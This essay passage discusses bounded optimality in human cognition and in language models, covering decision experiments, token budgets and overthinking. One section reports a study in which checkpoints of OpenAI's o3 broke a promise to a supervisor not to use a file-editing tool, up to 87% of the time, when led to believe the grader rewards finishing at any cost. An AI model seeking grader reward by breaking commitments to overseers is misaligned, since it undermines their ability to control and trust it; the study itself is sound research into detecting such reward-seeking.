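A theorist can avoid choosing a measure of cost by leaving costs out. Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes, two of the researchers behind the study of reading, argue in their commentary that bounded optimality needs no separate term for the cost of thinking once the theorist has specified the machine. In the example with three rules, r₃ loses because the deadline often comes before its seven seconds are up, so no separate penalty for time is needed. Lewis and Howes conclude that in this respect the separate term in Lieder and Griffiths's Equation 3 "adds neither expressive power nor theoretical constraint".

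In Russell and Subramanian's definition, utility depends only on what happens in the world, so thinking can lower an agent's score only by affecting what happens there. But people may also find thinking itself unpleasant. If two people have the same memory and speed but one of them hates mental arithmetic, a description of their cognitive machinery will not capture that difference. Lewis and Howes would handle this by letting utility depend on the agent's internal state. They warn that this requires a proper theory of what people find effortful, because otherwise the modeller gains another quantity to adjust.

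Lieder and Griffiths answer that their cost term follows from the definition that covers a whole life. This defends the term well, but it makes the size of the cost a fact about the person's life, so a modeller should estimate it rather than tune it. Dislike of effort fits this defence less well. If it counts as part of a person's utility, a lazy enough person is optimal when doing almost no thinking. A psychologist could at least measure the dislike on a different task, for instance by asking how much the person would pay to avoid ten minutes of arithmetic.

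### Finding the limits one at a time

Another proposal is to infer people's limits from their mistakes, but in a fixed order. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, compares this with the way astronomers used Newton's law of gravity. They calculated how the known planets should move and treated any remaining discrepancy as a sign that they had left something out. Once they had accounted for a subtle interaction between Jupiter and Saturn, they could see that Uranus was straying from its predicted path, which led them to Neptune in 1846.

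A psychologist using resource-rational analysis can treat each systematic departure from optimal behaviour as a sign that the model is missing a limit. Mistakes are more informative than successes because very different mechanisms can all produce the right answer. For the same reason, a shared wrong answer is better evidence that two students copied than a shared right answer.

Fleig-Goldstein's main example is Anderson's model of how people sort objects into categories, in which the ideal agent considers every possible grouping. Adam Sanborn, Thomas Griffiths and Daniel Navarro replaced the ideal with a "particle filter", a method that keeps only a limited number of groupings, chosen at random according to their probability. The method comes fairly close to the ideal when it keeps 100 groupings. When it keeps only one, it matches people most closely and reproduces two of their departures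 from the ideal: their answers depend on the order in which they see the objects, and about 10% of them choose a grouping that deserves a probability of 10%.

In the second round, Icard ran simulations and found that an agent that keeps ten groupings predicts better than one that keeps fewer, if the extra groupings use no extra resources. People seem to use only one. If they are making the best use of their resources, keeping a second grouping must use resources worth at least 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction. Similarly, an agent that always keeps the most likely grouping does slightly better than one that picks at random, so removing the randomness must use resources worth at least 2–3% of that difference.

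The evidence from the second round is weaker. A single random grouping explained two separate patterns in what people do, whereas the main reason to believe in the cost of a second grouping is that people apparently do not use one. For the cost of removing randomness, Icard can also cite independent evidence that the brain's computations are noisy. Fleig-Goldstein sees the danger and asks for the inferred costs to improve predictions in other areas, which has not yet been done. Astronomers could check for Neptune with a telescope, but a similar inference about Mercury failed. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, later named Vulcan. Nobody ever confirmed its existence, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. Fleig-Goldstein allows for the same outcome in psychology, where the assumption that people are optimal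 might turn out to be mistaken.

### Why start with few constraints

A second paper, *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026), defines a constraint as any psychological factor that impairs performance on a task in a given environment. This makes every agent optimal relative to its own constraints by definition, and the only remaining question is what those constraints are. One agent is more rational than another if its constraints are some but not all of the other's. An agent short of memory and an agent short of energy cannot be compared, so this approach does not produce the single ranking that scores do.

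The argument for starting with few constraints is that evidence can refute the assumption that a limit doesn't exist, but not the assumption that one does. Suppose one researcher thinks a person's memory for lists has no limit, and another thinks it has one. If there is a limit, a long enough list will prove the first researcher wrong. If there is none, the person will pass every test, but the second researcher can always say the limit lies just beyond the longest list so far. Someone who assumes no limit until the person fails, and then permanently switches to assuming a limit, will end up right either way.

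A researcher who assumes a limit from the start can either keep that assumption for ever or drop it after a long run of successes, and both options are worse. Keeping it means being wrong for ever if there is no limit. Dropping it is risky because the person might fail the next list, and the researcher would then have held the truth, abandoned it and had to return to it. Fleig-Goldstein shows that the reasoning extends to a series of hypotheses, each of which adds a constraint to the one before, just as a scientist fitting a curve should try a straight line before a quadratic and a quadratic before a cubic. A researcher who follows this order is guaranteed to reach the truth eventually and never abandon it afterwards, but there is no guarantee of how long this will take.

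### Too few samples

Fleig-Goldstein illustrates the series with four constraints on how people draw conclusions from evidence:

1. They cannot perceive every relevant fact, so they have to infer some.
2. Their memory is finite, so they can only approximate the ideal inference when the material is complex.
3. Sampling takes energy, so they can take only a limited number of samples.
4. They take too few samples for the energy they have.

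The first three constraints are limits in the ordinary sense, but the fourth looks like irrationality relabeled as a constraint. Consider the two-button agent, for which imagining an outcome takes a hundredth as long as pressing a button. It would earn the most by taking five samples per decision, but suppose it takes one and so misses about 3% of the successes it could have had. Its program is not optimal by Russell and Subramanian's definition, because its machine can run the five-sample program. By Fleig-Goldstein's definition, the agent has a fourth constraint and is doing as well as it can. The agent's behavior and losses are the same under both descriptions.

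Fleig-Goldstein anticipates the charge that this makes the theory empty, and replies that a constraint is the conditions under which poor performance occurs, not the poor performance itself. A limit on memory, for example, is the fact that someone can recall lists only up to a certain length. This works for the second constraint, which a psychologist can state as a number of items without knowing what the best possible memory would do. The fourth is different because "too few" means fewer than would be best, so one must first work out the optimum under the other three constraints and then notice that the agent falls below it. One could restate the constraint neutrally, as a tendency to take one sample even when samples are quick. That is a claim about the agent that further tests could refute, but adding that the agent is optimal given this tendency tells us nothing more.

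Fleig-Goldstein assumes for simplicity that researchers observe only behaviour, such as choices and answers, and have no physiological data. An agent with plenty of energy that takes one sample can make exactly the same choices as an agent with only enough energy for one. Researchers have to know how much energy was available to tell the fourth constraint from a stricter version of the third, and they may never be able to learn that from choices alone.

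The guarantee about the order of inquiry would give a researcher just as good a reason to start with few constraints if we called all four of them faults. It is therefore a good argument about how to discover what people are like, but it cannot show which discoveries excuse them. Someone who wants to judge the agent has to stop adding constraints before the fourth.

One way to find the stopping place is to intervene. A psychologist could ask or pay the agent to take five samples, without giving it more time or energy. If it then takes five, the five-sample program was in L(M) all along, and taking one was a choice of program. Similarly, if Anna can read the weather data properly when someone asks her to, her mind is able to do it, and that conclusion doesn't depend on an assumption about her architecture. A defender could still say that she is unable to think of doing so unprompted. The experiment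 can't settle whether that is a limit on Anna or a fault in how she thinks.

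## How close people come to the bounded optimum

Experimenters can avoid part of the dispute about limits by setting the penalties themselves. If a game deducts 30 points for every second of thought, researchers don't have to infer that penalty from the player's behavior. Experiments that compare people with a computed optimum differ in how many of their numbers come from the rules and how many the researchers fitted afterwards.

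### When to stop looking

In the simplest of these games, a person watches noisy evidence and decides when to stop looking and answer. *Optimality and Some of Its Discontents* (Holmes and Cohen, 2014) reviews two such experiments. In one, 20 people judged the motion of dots on a screen. In the other, 60 people judged whether stars filled more than half of 100 positions. Participants earned a reward for each right answer and were told to earn as much as possible in blocks that each lasted a fixed number of minutes. Those who looked longer made fewer mistakes but completed fewer rounds.

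The standard model of such decisions is a running tally. Evidence pushes the tally towards the right answer, noise pushes it back and forth, and the person answers when it reaches a threshold. If the difficulty stays the same from round to round, no other procedure reaches a given accuracy in less time on average, so the theorist does not have to guess which procedures a brain can run. For a signal of clarity g and a threshold h,

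error rate p = 1/(1 + e^(2gh))

decision time = h(1 − 2p)

rewards per second = (1 − p)/(decision time + D),

where D is the rest of the round, including the wait for the next display. Suppose g is 1 and D is 2 seconds.

| Threshold | Right answers | Decision time | Right answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| three quarters of the best | 73% | 0.22 seconds | 19.6 |
| the best | 79% | 0.37 seconds | 19.9 |
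| a quarter above the best | 84% | 0.55 seconds | 19.7 |
| twice the best | 93% | 1.13 seconds | 17.9 |

At the best threshold, decision time and error rate always stand in the same relation:

decision time/D = 1 ÷ [1/(p·ln((1 − p)/p)) + 1/(1 − 2p)].

The formula gives an optimal decision time of 17% of the rest of the round for someone who gets 10% of answers wrong, and 19% for someone who gets 20% wrong. It contains no number that researchers could adjust to make participants look closer to optimal. The experimenters set most of the non-decision time, and they used the model only to separate decision time from the time it takes to see the display and press a key. But the formula takes the clarity of the signal as given, so a participant who gets a weaker signal by paying little attention can still fit it exactly.

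The 30% of participants who earned the most came close to this optimum. Some of that closeness is unsurprising, since they were selected for high earnings. Most of the others earned substantially less because they took longer and were more accurate than the optimum requires.

One explanation for slow decisions is that people dislike being wrong, which the model represents with a fitted weight on accuracy. Another is that they misjudge the length of the wait, D. A longer wait makes it worth taking more care over each answer, so someone who is unsure of D and prepares for the worst case will decide slowly. This explanation fitted the data best, but it also relied on a fitted number.

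In a 2011 study described by Holmes and Cohen, Balci and colleagues tested whether imprecise timing keeps people from reaching the optimum. Seventeen people judged moving dots over at least 13 sessions and took a separate test of how well they could time an interval. Those with poorer timing were further from the optimum, and the timing test accounted for the distance better than the fitted weight on accuracy did. With practice, performance on the easier displays became indistinguishable from the optimum. The group was small, but this is good evidence that the limit is real, because the researchers measured it on a different task from the one it was meant to explain.

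People remained too slow on the two hardest displays. In one of them the dots moved entirely at random, so the best policy was to guess immediately. Holmes and Cohen suggest that changing the threshold for each level of difficulty takes mental effort. A single threshold for all the displays would have earned almost as much, and it matches what participants did in the later sessions. If changing the threshold does take effort, participants may have been optimal. But when a better policy gains so little, assuming even a tiny amount of effort is enough to make people count as optimal without it. Nobody had measured the effort in this task, and Holmes and Cohen call for an independent measurement.

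In other experiments, people came closer to the maximum reward, earning 97–99% of it on average when they knew that one answer was more likely or paid more. Some caution about these figures seems warranted, because the table shows that someone who takes nearly 50% too long over each decision still earns 99% of the maximum. *Of monkeys and men* adds that studies of this kind fitted only models with a fixed threshold, so they do not show how people compare with a model whose threshold changes during the decision.

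### Anchoring when time or errors are costly

In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People's estimates of the true figure were then biased towards the number on the wheel, an effect called anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have in mind and adjust it, but not far enough.

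If each adjustment to an estimate takes time, it may be best to stop early. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people adjust more when errors are penalized and less when time is. After seeing ten earlier departures, participants saw a bus timetable and the time at which someone reached the stop, and predicted when that person would leave. Depending on the condition, they lost either 0 or 30 points per second of thought and either 0 or 10 points per unit of error. When both penalties applied, another second was worth taking only if it would reduce the expected error by more than three units.

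In the first experiment, 24 people (after exclusions) started from their own first guess. In the second, 43 people first said whether the departure would be before or after a time the experimenters chose. The table shows the average adjustment as a share of the distance from the estimated starting point to the correct answer.

| Condition | Own starting point | Starting point provided |
|---|---|---|
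| Neither time nor errors costly | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Only errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Only time costly | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |

All the differences are in the predicted direction, and the experimenters set both costs in advance, so this is solid evidence that people adapt but weaker evidence that they adapt by the right amount. When only time cost money, people would have earned the most by clicking anywhere immediately. They still moved a fifth to a quarter of the way towards the correct answer, which earned them nothing. Perhaps their first thought already took account of the timetable, or perhaps they simply wanted to be right.

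The percentages also don't measure distance from the optimum, because the "correct" answer was partly random. Suppose a bus is equally likely to be on time or ten minutes late, and nothing indicates which. Always guessing five minutes gives the lowest possible average error, but the method in the table would show a starting point of five minutes and no adjustment. This problem doesn't undermine the comparison between conditions, because the researchers varied the costs independently of the buses' delays.

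Lieder and colleagues report that detailed model comparisons also favoured rational adjustment. They acknowledge that, because they tested only two levels of each cost, they cannot tell whether people adjust gradually or just switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

A larger set of experiments casts doubt on the adjustment process. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, December 2025) formalizes the theory that people stop adjusting too early. The formal version implies that people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. The researchers could not confirm this effect in four studies with 898 participants. In two of the studies, they replaced the usual format with a visual scale or a choice between two answers so that people could respond faster, and the anchoring effect vanished.

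This was a demanding test because time was the limit the theory relied on, and the researchers tried it in new formats. They did not compute a bounded optimum, and restricting someone's time is different from charging for it, so their result does not refute the effect of costs in the bus experiments. But it undermines the explanation that this effect comes from people adjusting away from the anchor in small steps. If people do not take such steps, calculating how many they should take means optimizing over the wrong set of procedures. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the model but still think some form of adjustment is the most promising idea in the field.

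### Planning a route

Planning is harder to study because many lines of thought can lead to the same choice. In four online experiments published in 2022, psychologists addressed this problem by having people click on the possibilities they wanted to consider. In the first experiment, 95 participants moved a spider three steps through a web. Each of the 16 stops hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. Each click revealed the value of one stop and was followed by a three-second delay. There were eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks.

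The researchers computed the best policy for each possible cost λ of a click. Before any clicks, every route is worth 0 points on average. Half the time, the first click reveals a gain, which averages 7.5 points. After a loss, the player can take another route, so the click is worth 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75 points. If λ is higher than that, the player should move without clicking.

The experimenters set a three-second delay, but they did not control how much a player valued that time. They estimated λ for each player from that player's own clicks, so a player who clicked a lot would get a low λ. They also tested the fitted models on held-out rounds, which guards against fitting noise but does not show that λ measures how much the player valued the time.

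One comparison avoids the fitted cost by measuring players' average reward against the most they could have earned with the same number of clicks, had they chosen the best places to click. Players earned 0.92 points a round less than this maximum and 4.94 more than they would have by clicking at random. They were therefore good at choosing where to look, but this comparison cannot show whether they looked too much or too little. When deciding whether to stop, they gave too little weight to how far the best route was ahead of the second best.

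The second experiment, with 298 people, varied where the large gains and losses were. When these are at the first stop of each route, it is best to check all the first stops before looking further, and when they are at the last stop, it is best to follow one route to its end. Players changed their order of search accordingly. This result depends much less on the fitted cost, because the game's designers chose where the large amounts would be.

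In the third experiment, 291 people could click on stops in any order. When the largest amounts were at the end, they usually looked there first. When amounts were equally large everywhere, 92.4% of their clicks followed the order of travel, compared with 75.5% for the optimal policy. The researchers suggested that thinking about a journey out of order takes extra mental effort, and added a fitted preference for the forward order to the model. Fleig-Goldstein recommends this procedure, treating a gap between people and the optimum as a clue that the model leaves out a limit.

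In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested the model on a new task, in which 93 people acted as travel agents and typed city names to look up hotel prices. The optimal model with the forward preference predicted their searches best. Without the preference, it predicted them less well than a simple rule that checks nearby cities first. The preference therefore carried over, as a real limit should. But the researchers estimated its strength again from the new behaviour, so they confirmed that the preference exists without predicting its size. They also had no separate measure of how much effort it takes to think out of order.

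These tasks used small maps that stayed on the screen, so players hardly had to remember anything. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* studies a much harder game and reports that players think longer when extra thought is worth more. This is evidence of adaptation, but it doesn't show how close players come to the bounded optimum, because nobody can compute the best chess program for a human brain.

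Lieder reports in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* that people choosing between bets, a task for which the best strategy can be computed, were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. The meaning of such a percentage depends on what counts as zero.

### Moving away from the evidence

Limited resources can more easily explain why someone stops short of the right answer than why someone moves away from it. Suppose a person has a degree of belief of 0.9 in a claim, then accepts evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds should fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, a degree of belief of about 0.82. Someone who gives the evidence too little thought might stop at 0.86 or stay at 0.9, but should not end up at 0.95.

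In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, a group of philosophers and psychologists gave examples of people becoming more confident in a belief after receiving evidence against it. In the 1950s, Leon Festinger and colleagues studied a cult that had predicted the date on which the world would end. When the date passed uneventfully, its members became more convinced of the cult's teachings. In 1975, Daniel Batson gave Christians an invented news story about newly discovered letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that it was a fraud. Believers who accepted the story became more confident that Jesus was the Son of God, while those who rejected it did not change their views.

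Perception can also err in the opposite direction from what experience would predict. When a large box and a small box weigh the same, people feel the small one as heavier. Large things are usually heavier than small ones, so a person who relied on that expectation would feel the large one as heavier. In 2019, Won and colleagues found a stranger case using a stack of three boxes, one weighing 250 grams and the others 30 grams each. The 250-gram box felt heavier alone than the whole stack did.

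Defenders of rational models have explained some milder cases of beliefs hardening by supposing that people take unwelcome evidence as a sign that its source is unreliable. Batson's experiment counts against that explanation for his own participants, because the ones who became more confident were those who had accepted the story. Others have explained the original weight illusion by supposing that people also judge the boxes' density. The stack experiment was a harder test, and the commentators doubt that this explanation can account for the result, because no consistent set of estimates makes one box heavier than a stack that includes it.

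A defender of bounded optimality could instead reply that it does not require coherent beliefs. If giving up a central belief is painful enough, holding on to it more tightly might score higher than abandoning it. To show this, someone would have to measure the pain separately from the stubbornness it is supposed to explain.

### Losses that anyone could see coming

Procrastination raises a different difficulty, because it can lead to large losses that take almost no thought to avoid. Suppose Anna must pay a €100 fine unless she fills in a five-minute form by Friday. She remembers it every evening and puts it off. If her time is worth €20 an hour, five minutes are worth less than €2. The delay would be the best use of her resources only if filling in the form were about as bad for her as losing €100.

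Lieder explains procrastination by a tendency to act on immediate costs and benefits. This rule works well when they favour the same action as the long-term ones, so on this view people procrastinate because they use it in situations where the two conflict. Lieder and colleagues built a to-do list app that awards points for tasks so that the immediate and long-term benefits agree, and Lieder reports that it helps people overcome procrastination. This supports the idea that immediate rewards drive the behaviour, but it does not show that a short-sighted rule is the best one a human mind can run.

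The planning experiments suggest that people can do better. When the large amounts were at the end of each route, players looked ahead and accepted small early losses. The researchers think people may do this less in ordinary life because they seldom get so much practice with quick, reliable feedback. None of the four experiments tested this by removing the feedback. Other experiments that Lieder describes offer some support, because people who began by thinking too little or too much learned to correct this. Lack of practice could excuse someone who does not know what works, but not Anna, who knows about the fine.

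### Adaptation, nearness and fit

People adapt to costs in all of these games, but they can adapt in the right direction without being near the optimum. For example, the agent with two buttons should take five samples when sampling is quick and one when it is slow. If it takes nine and five instead, it correctly takes fewer when sampling is slow, but it still takes too many in both cases.

The evidence that people come close to the bounded optimum is strongest for practised observers judging the easier moving-dot displays, because the formula for the optimum has no cost fitted to their behaviour. The route planners also earned close to the best reward available for the number of clicks they made. The first comparison takes as given how clear the signal is to the observer, and the second takes as given how often the planner clicks.

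A model with a fitted cost can predict a player's next click better than other models do, but the player may still not be clicking the right number of times. To check, a psychologist would also need to measure how much each player values three seconds, for instance by offering to sell them a shorter delay.

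## Applying the standard to trained AI models

Anyone who runs a language model can count its computing steps and look up their price, whereas psychologists have to estimate how much thinking a person has done and how much the person minded doing it. The model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Reasoning models write a long passage of working before they answer, and researchers usually measure their effort by the number of tokens in that passage.

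In a trained model, the machine is harder to distinguish from the program. An engineer writes a chess program, but the part of a language model that does the reasoning comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well.

### What counts as the machine

An engineer who is about to train a model can treat the chips and the network's design as the machine and the weights as the program. A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each can then run 2 to the power of 112 billion programs, and training is a search among them. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's setting, in which the designer controls the program but not the machine.

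A user cannot change a model's weights, and may prefer to count them as part of the machine. The program is then the text that the model works from. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) describe language models this way in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, treating the text as memory and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the input) as the program. They found a prompt that makes a version of Meta's Llama 4 correctly apply all 1,857 rules of a simple system that can simulate any computer. The model can therefore carry out any algorithm, as long as software keeps feeding it successive parts of a text that can grow without limit. Networks with random weights can do so too, once a separately trained code translates the symbols for them. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a network easier to program but does not expand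 what it can compute. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, had already constructed a single network that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt and enough intermediate steps.

These theorems concern what a model can eventually compute, so they exclude almost nothing from L(M). The limits that matter for bounded optimality are how many tokens the model can write before someone needs the answer and how much text it can take in at once.

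A model's reasoning is an odd thing to treat as a program, because the model writes it while running. If the software always picks the most probable token, the weights and the question determine every word. Only one passage of reasoning is then possible for a given model and question, so it counts as optimal however much it rambles. The standard is informative only if some of the text can vary, such as the instructions that come with the question.

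An engineer building a product may also count the tools and software around the model as part of the machine. *MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overthinking as a failure of resource-rational metareasoning and adds a controller outside the model that regulates whether reasoning continues, changes direction or stops. The program then includes the controller's rules, which the engineer can improve without changing the model's weights.

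### One long answer to an easy question

R1-Distill is an open model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's larger model R1. *When2Think* (2026) reports that R1-Distill writes an average of 1,199 tokens on the easiest of the five levels in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. That is not far above the best budget for the easiest level, which *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts at about 1,000 tokens, compared with 7,500 for the hardest.

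To say whether an answer is too long, we need a way of scoring it. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) uses

utility = (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) − λ × tokens,

where λ is the price of a token. Suppose half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard. It gets every easy question right, whether it spends 200 tokens or 1,200. It gets 80% of the hard ones right after 6,000 tokens, but only 30% after 200. By default it spends 1,200 tokens on each easy question and 6,000 on each hard one. If a right answer is worth as much as 20,000 tokens, its average score is ½ × (1 − 0.06) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.72.

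| What can vary | Best alternative | Score of the alternative | The model's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| the weights | retrain the model to spend 200 tokens on easy questions and 6,000 on hard ones | 0.745 | 0.025 |
| only the instructions in the prompt | tell the model to be brief, which cuts every answer to 200 tokens | 0.64 | 0 |
| the rules of an outside controller | stop after 400 tokens on easy questions, and use 200 extra on hard ones | 0.735 | 0.015 |

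The model writes the same 1,200 tokens in every row. Writing them is the best it can do if only the instructions can be changed, but it is wasteful if the weights or the controller can be changed.

The numbers in the example above are invented, but researchers have found weights that divide effort better. *Learning When to Think* (2026) further trained a model that reasoned at length by default, teaching it to answer easy problems briefly. The model in *When2Think* reasons at length on about 20% of the easiest problems and over 70% of the hardest. On the hardest level, it matches R1-Distill's accuracy with 2,276 fewer tokens. If the weights are the program and both networks run on the same machine, R1-Distill therefore falls short of the standard on these problems for any positive penalty per token.

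If the standard doesn't penalize token use, the 1,200-token answer is as good as the 200-token one. But *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) argues that further reasoning can undo an answer that was already correct. *When More Thinking Hurts* reports that one model's accuracy was 54% when it wrote 6,000 to 8,000 tokens without being forced to, and 47% when it wrote 12,000 to 16,000. Accuracy was similarly lower, 48% compared with 54%, when the researchers forced the longer reasoning, which suggests that the drop is not due only to harder questions getting longer answers.

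### The training reward and the designer's aim

The price of a token is only one part of the utility function. The formal definition of bounded optimality leaves that function to the designer, but training selects weights by a reward, which is the designer's attempt to measure what they want. The reward and the utility function can differ even on how long an answer should be. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) point out in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that DeepSeek trained R1 by rewarding correct final answers. That reward doesn't penalize a needlessly long answer, though a company that pays for the tokens would prefer a short one.

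A larger conflict arises when a model learns to seek a high score from whatever grades its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves like one that pursues the designer's aim whenever the grader rewards that aim. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone does not separate an agent's goals from its flaws, so Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed and observed the effect on its behaviour.

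Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Describing two opposed authorities matters because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume its users like the same thing.

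Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed for a coding task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had already broken the promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so its behaviour changed mainly because of the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

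In tests of coding style, the model also tended to follow the grader's preferences more as training went on, while its tendency to favor one non-grader authority over another changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tests and uncertain on others, so the results do not show that the model pursues reward everywhere.

If the grader rewards finishing, breaking the promise earns a high reward but serves the designer's aim badly. We should therefore use the reward to predict the model's behavior and the designer's aim to judge it. In this experiment even the reward is ambiguous, because the documents were fiction. A model that broke its promise for an imaginary grader gained nothing. Only a standard that allows for mistaken beliefs, such as Lieder and Griffiths's Equation 4, could count breaking the promise as optimal.

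### Does economy emerge by itself?

Hu and colleagues argue that models learn to use their resources well even if nobody rewards them for economy. In their puzzles, a lamp lights only when two particular switches out of sixteen are both on. The model sees a record of several trials, each listing the position of every switch and whether the lamp lit, and has to name the two switches.

The model can check pairs of switches one at a time against the whole record, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs that do not fit. In the worst case, the work for either method grows with the number of trials times the square of the number of switches. Checking pairs needs little memory. Elimination needs more, because the model must keep track of every remaining pair, but it can narrow them down quickly.

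Hu and colleagues made 3,000 of these puzzles, with 3 to 16 candidate variables in place of the switches, ten logical rules, and up to five more trials than the minimum needed. They gave them to four models: DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-Next. Another language model labelled the method used in each answer. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 86 of 100 answers.

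With about three variables, all four models mostly checked pairs. They shifted towards elimination as the number of variables grew, and slightly back towards checking pairs when they had more trials to read. The shift towards elimination was weaker in the DeepSeek models on XOR, under which the lamp lights when exactly one of the two switches is on, and on its opposite, XNOR. The Qwen models hardly used elimination on these two rules. The reasoning models stayed accurate on every rule, while the other two models became less accurate on XOR and XNOR as the puzzles grew.

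Hu and colleagues say the exception occurs because XOR does not let a model rule out pairs quickly, but a count suggests otherwise. Suppose eight of the sixteen switches are on in a trial, and each of the 120 possible pairs is equally likely to be correct.

| Rule | Pairs left if the lamp lights | Pairs left if it stays dark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| both switches on | 28 | 92 | 77 |
| exactly one on (XOR) | 64 | 56 | 60 |

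An XOR trial rules out more pairs on average, but it never rules out any individual switch. When a lamp that needs both switches lights up, the model no longer has to keep track of the eight switches that were off. After an XOR trial, it has to keep track of which combinations are still possible. Avoiding elimination may therefore be a sensible way to save memory, but nobody measured how much memory it saves or how useful that memory is.

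The best statistical model also fits only modestly. It predicts the method from the logarithm of the number of pairs, the number of trials and their interaction. Its pseudo R-squared is 0.160, where 0 means the predictors don't help. The number of pairs alone gives 0.147. Wrong labels probably account for some of the unexplained variation, but the size of the puzzle clearly leaves much of the choice of method unexplained.

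The study shows that models adapt to difficulty. That is well short of showing that resource rationality is "an emergent property of inference-time scaling itself", where inference-time scaling means letting a model compute more before it answers. Hu and colleagues did not weigh token or memory use against accuracy, or work out which method was best for each puzzle, so we cannot tell whether the models switched at the right point. For example, the two families may differ on XOR because memory is scarcer for Qwen than for DeepSeek, in which case both could be doing the best they can, or because one of them uses a poor method.

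The models may also have copied the habit from their training text, which was written by people, who also change methods when a puzzle gets bigger. Hu and colleagues allow that longer reasoning may reflect limits on a model's ability to keep track of intermediate results, instead of a decision about resources. A better test would make each model solve the same puzzles by both methods, record its accuracy and token use, and check whether it switches where the better method changes.

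### Fit against complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of explanation to training itself. They were able to compute ideal solutions because they trained small networks on simple tasks: predicting balls drawn from urns, fitting straight-line relationships, and sorting items into two classes.

In the urn task, each network was given draws from a fixed collection of urns and could learn to predict in two ways. A memorising predictor stores the mixture in each urn and infers which urn the draws come from. A generalising predictor allows for any mixture of balls and estimates it from the draws. Suppose the collection has only two urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red. After ten red balls in a row, the memoriser gives another red ball a probability of 0.80, because no urn in the collection is redder. The generaliser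 gives it 11/12, or about 0.92.

The memoriser predicts the training data better, yet networks trained on many urns behaved like the generaliser. With a middling number of urns, they behaved like the generaliser first and turned into memorisers later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between fit and complexity:

log odds of memorising over generalising = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK.

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memoriser fits the training data than the generaliser does, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, then raised the result to a power β. Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, ΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 10. After 2,500 steps, the log odds are 5 − 10 = −5, so the memoriser gets a weight of less than 1%. The two predictors are level after 10,000 steps. If ΔK were 20,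 they would be level only after 40,000.

The formula has three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the networks' predictions under some training conditions and also tested the formula on others. Across variations in the size of the network and the task, it explained 97% of the variance in the straight-line task on average, matched 92% of the classifications, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the urn predictions. It also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than the number of urns, although the last two measurements departed from the predicted curve.

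This fit is much closer than the one for the switch puzzles, and it covers new conditions. But in these tasks two predictors explain nearly all of the networks' behaviour, and the formula covers only sequences like those in training. The strength of the preference for simplicity is also fitted to the behaviour it explains. A network that generalises early is optimal only if we count that preference among its constraints. There is some reason to do so, because the fitted preference weakened as the networks got wider, as we would expect if it reflects a shortage of capacity.

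The choice of utility function matters here as well. The memoriser does better on the training loss, but a designer who wants good predictions for new urns would prefer the generaliser, so further training can make the network worse for that designer's purposes.

### Whether models spend effort where it pays

A model that uses its tokens well should keep working when more work is likely to help and stop when it is not. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with six open reasoning models on visual puzzles and two other kinds of task. The models tended to write more about the visual puzzles that took people longer. But people spent about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas the models' successful attempts were about 21% shorter than their failed ones.

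A policy of persisting could be worthwhile even if most long attempts fail because, as Wang points out, an agent has to decide whether to continue before it knows how the attempt will end. The comparison also mixes different models, each of which tried each puzzle once, so the same pattern could arise because abler models need fewer tokens. Wang proposes giving the same model randomly chosen token budgets on the same puzzles. The extra work is useful if accuracy keeps rising with the budget, but contributes little if accuracy levels off.

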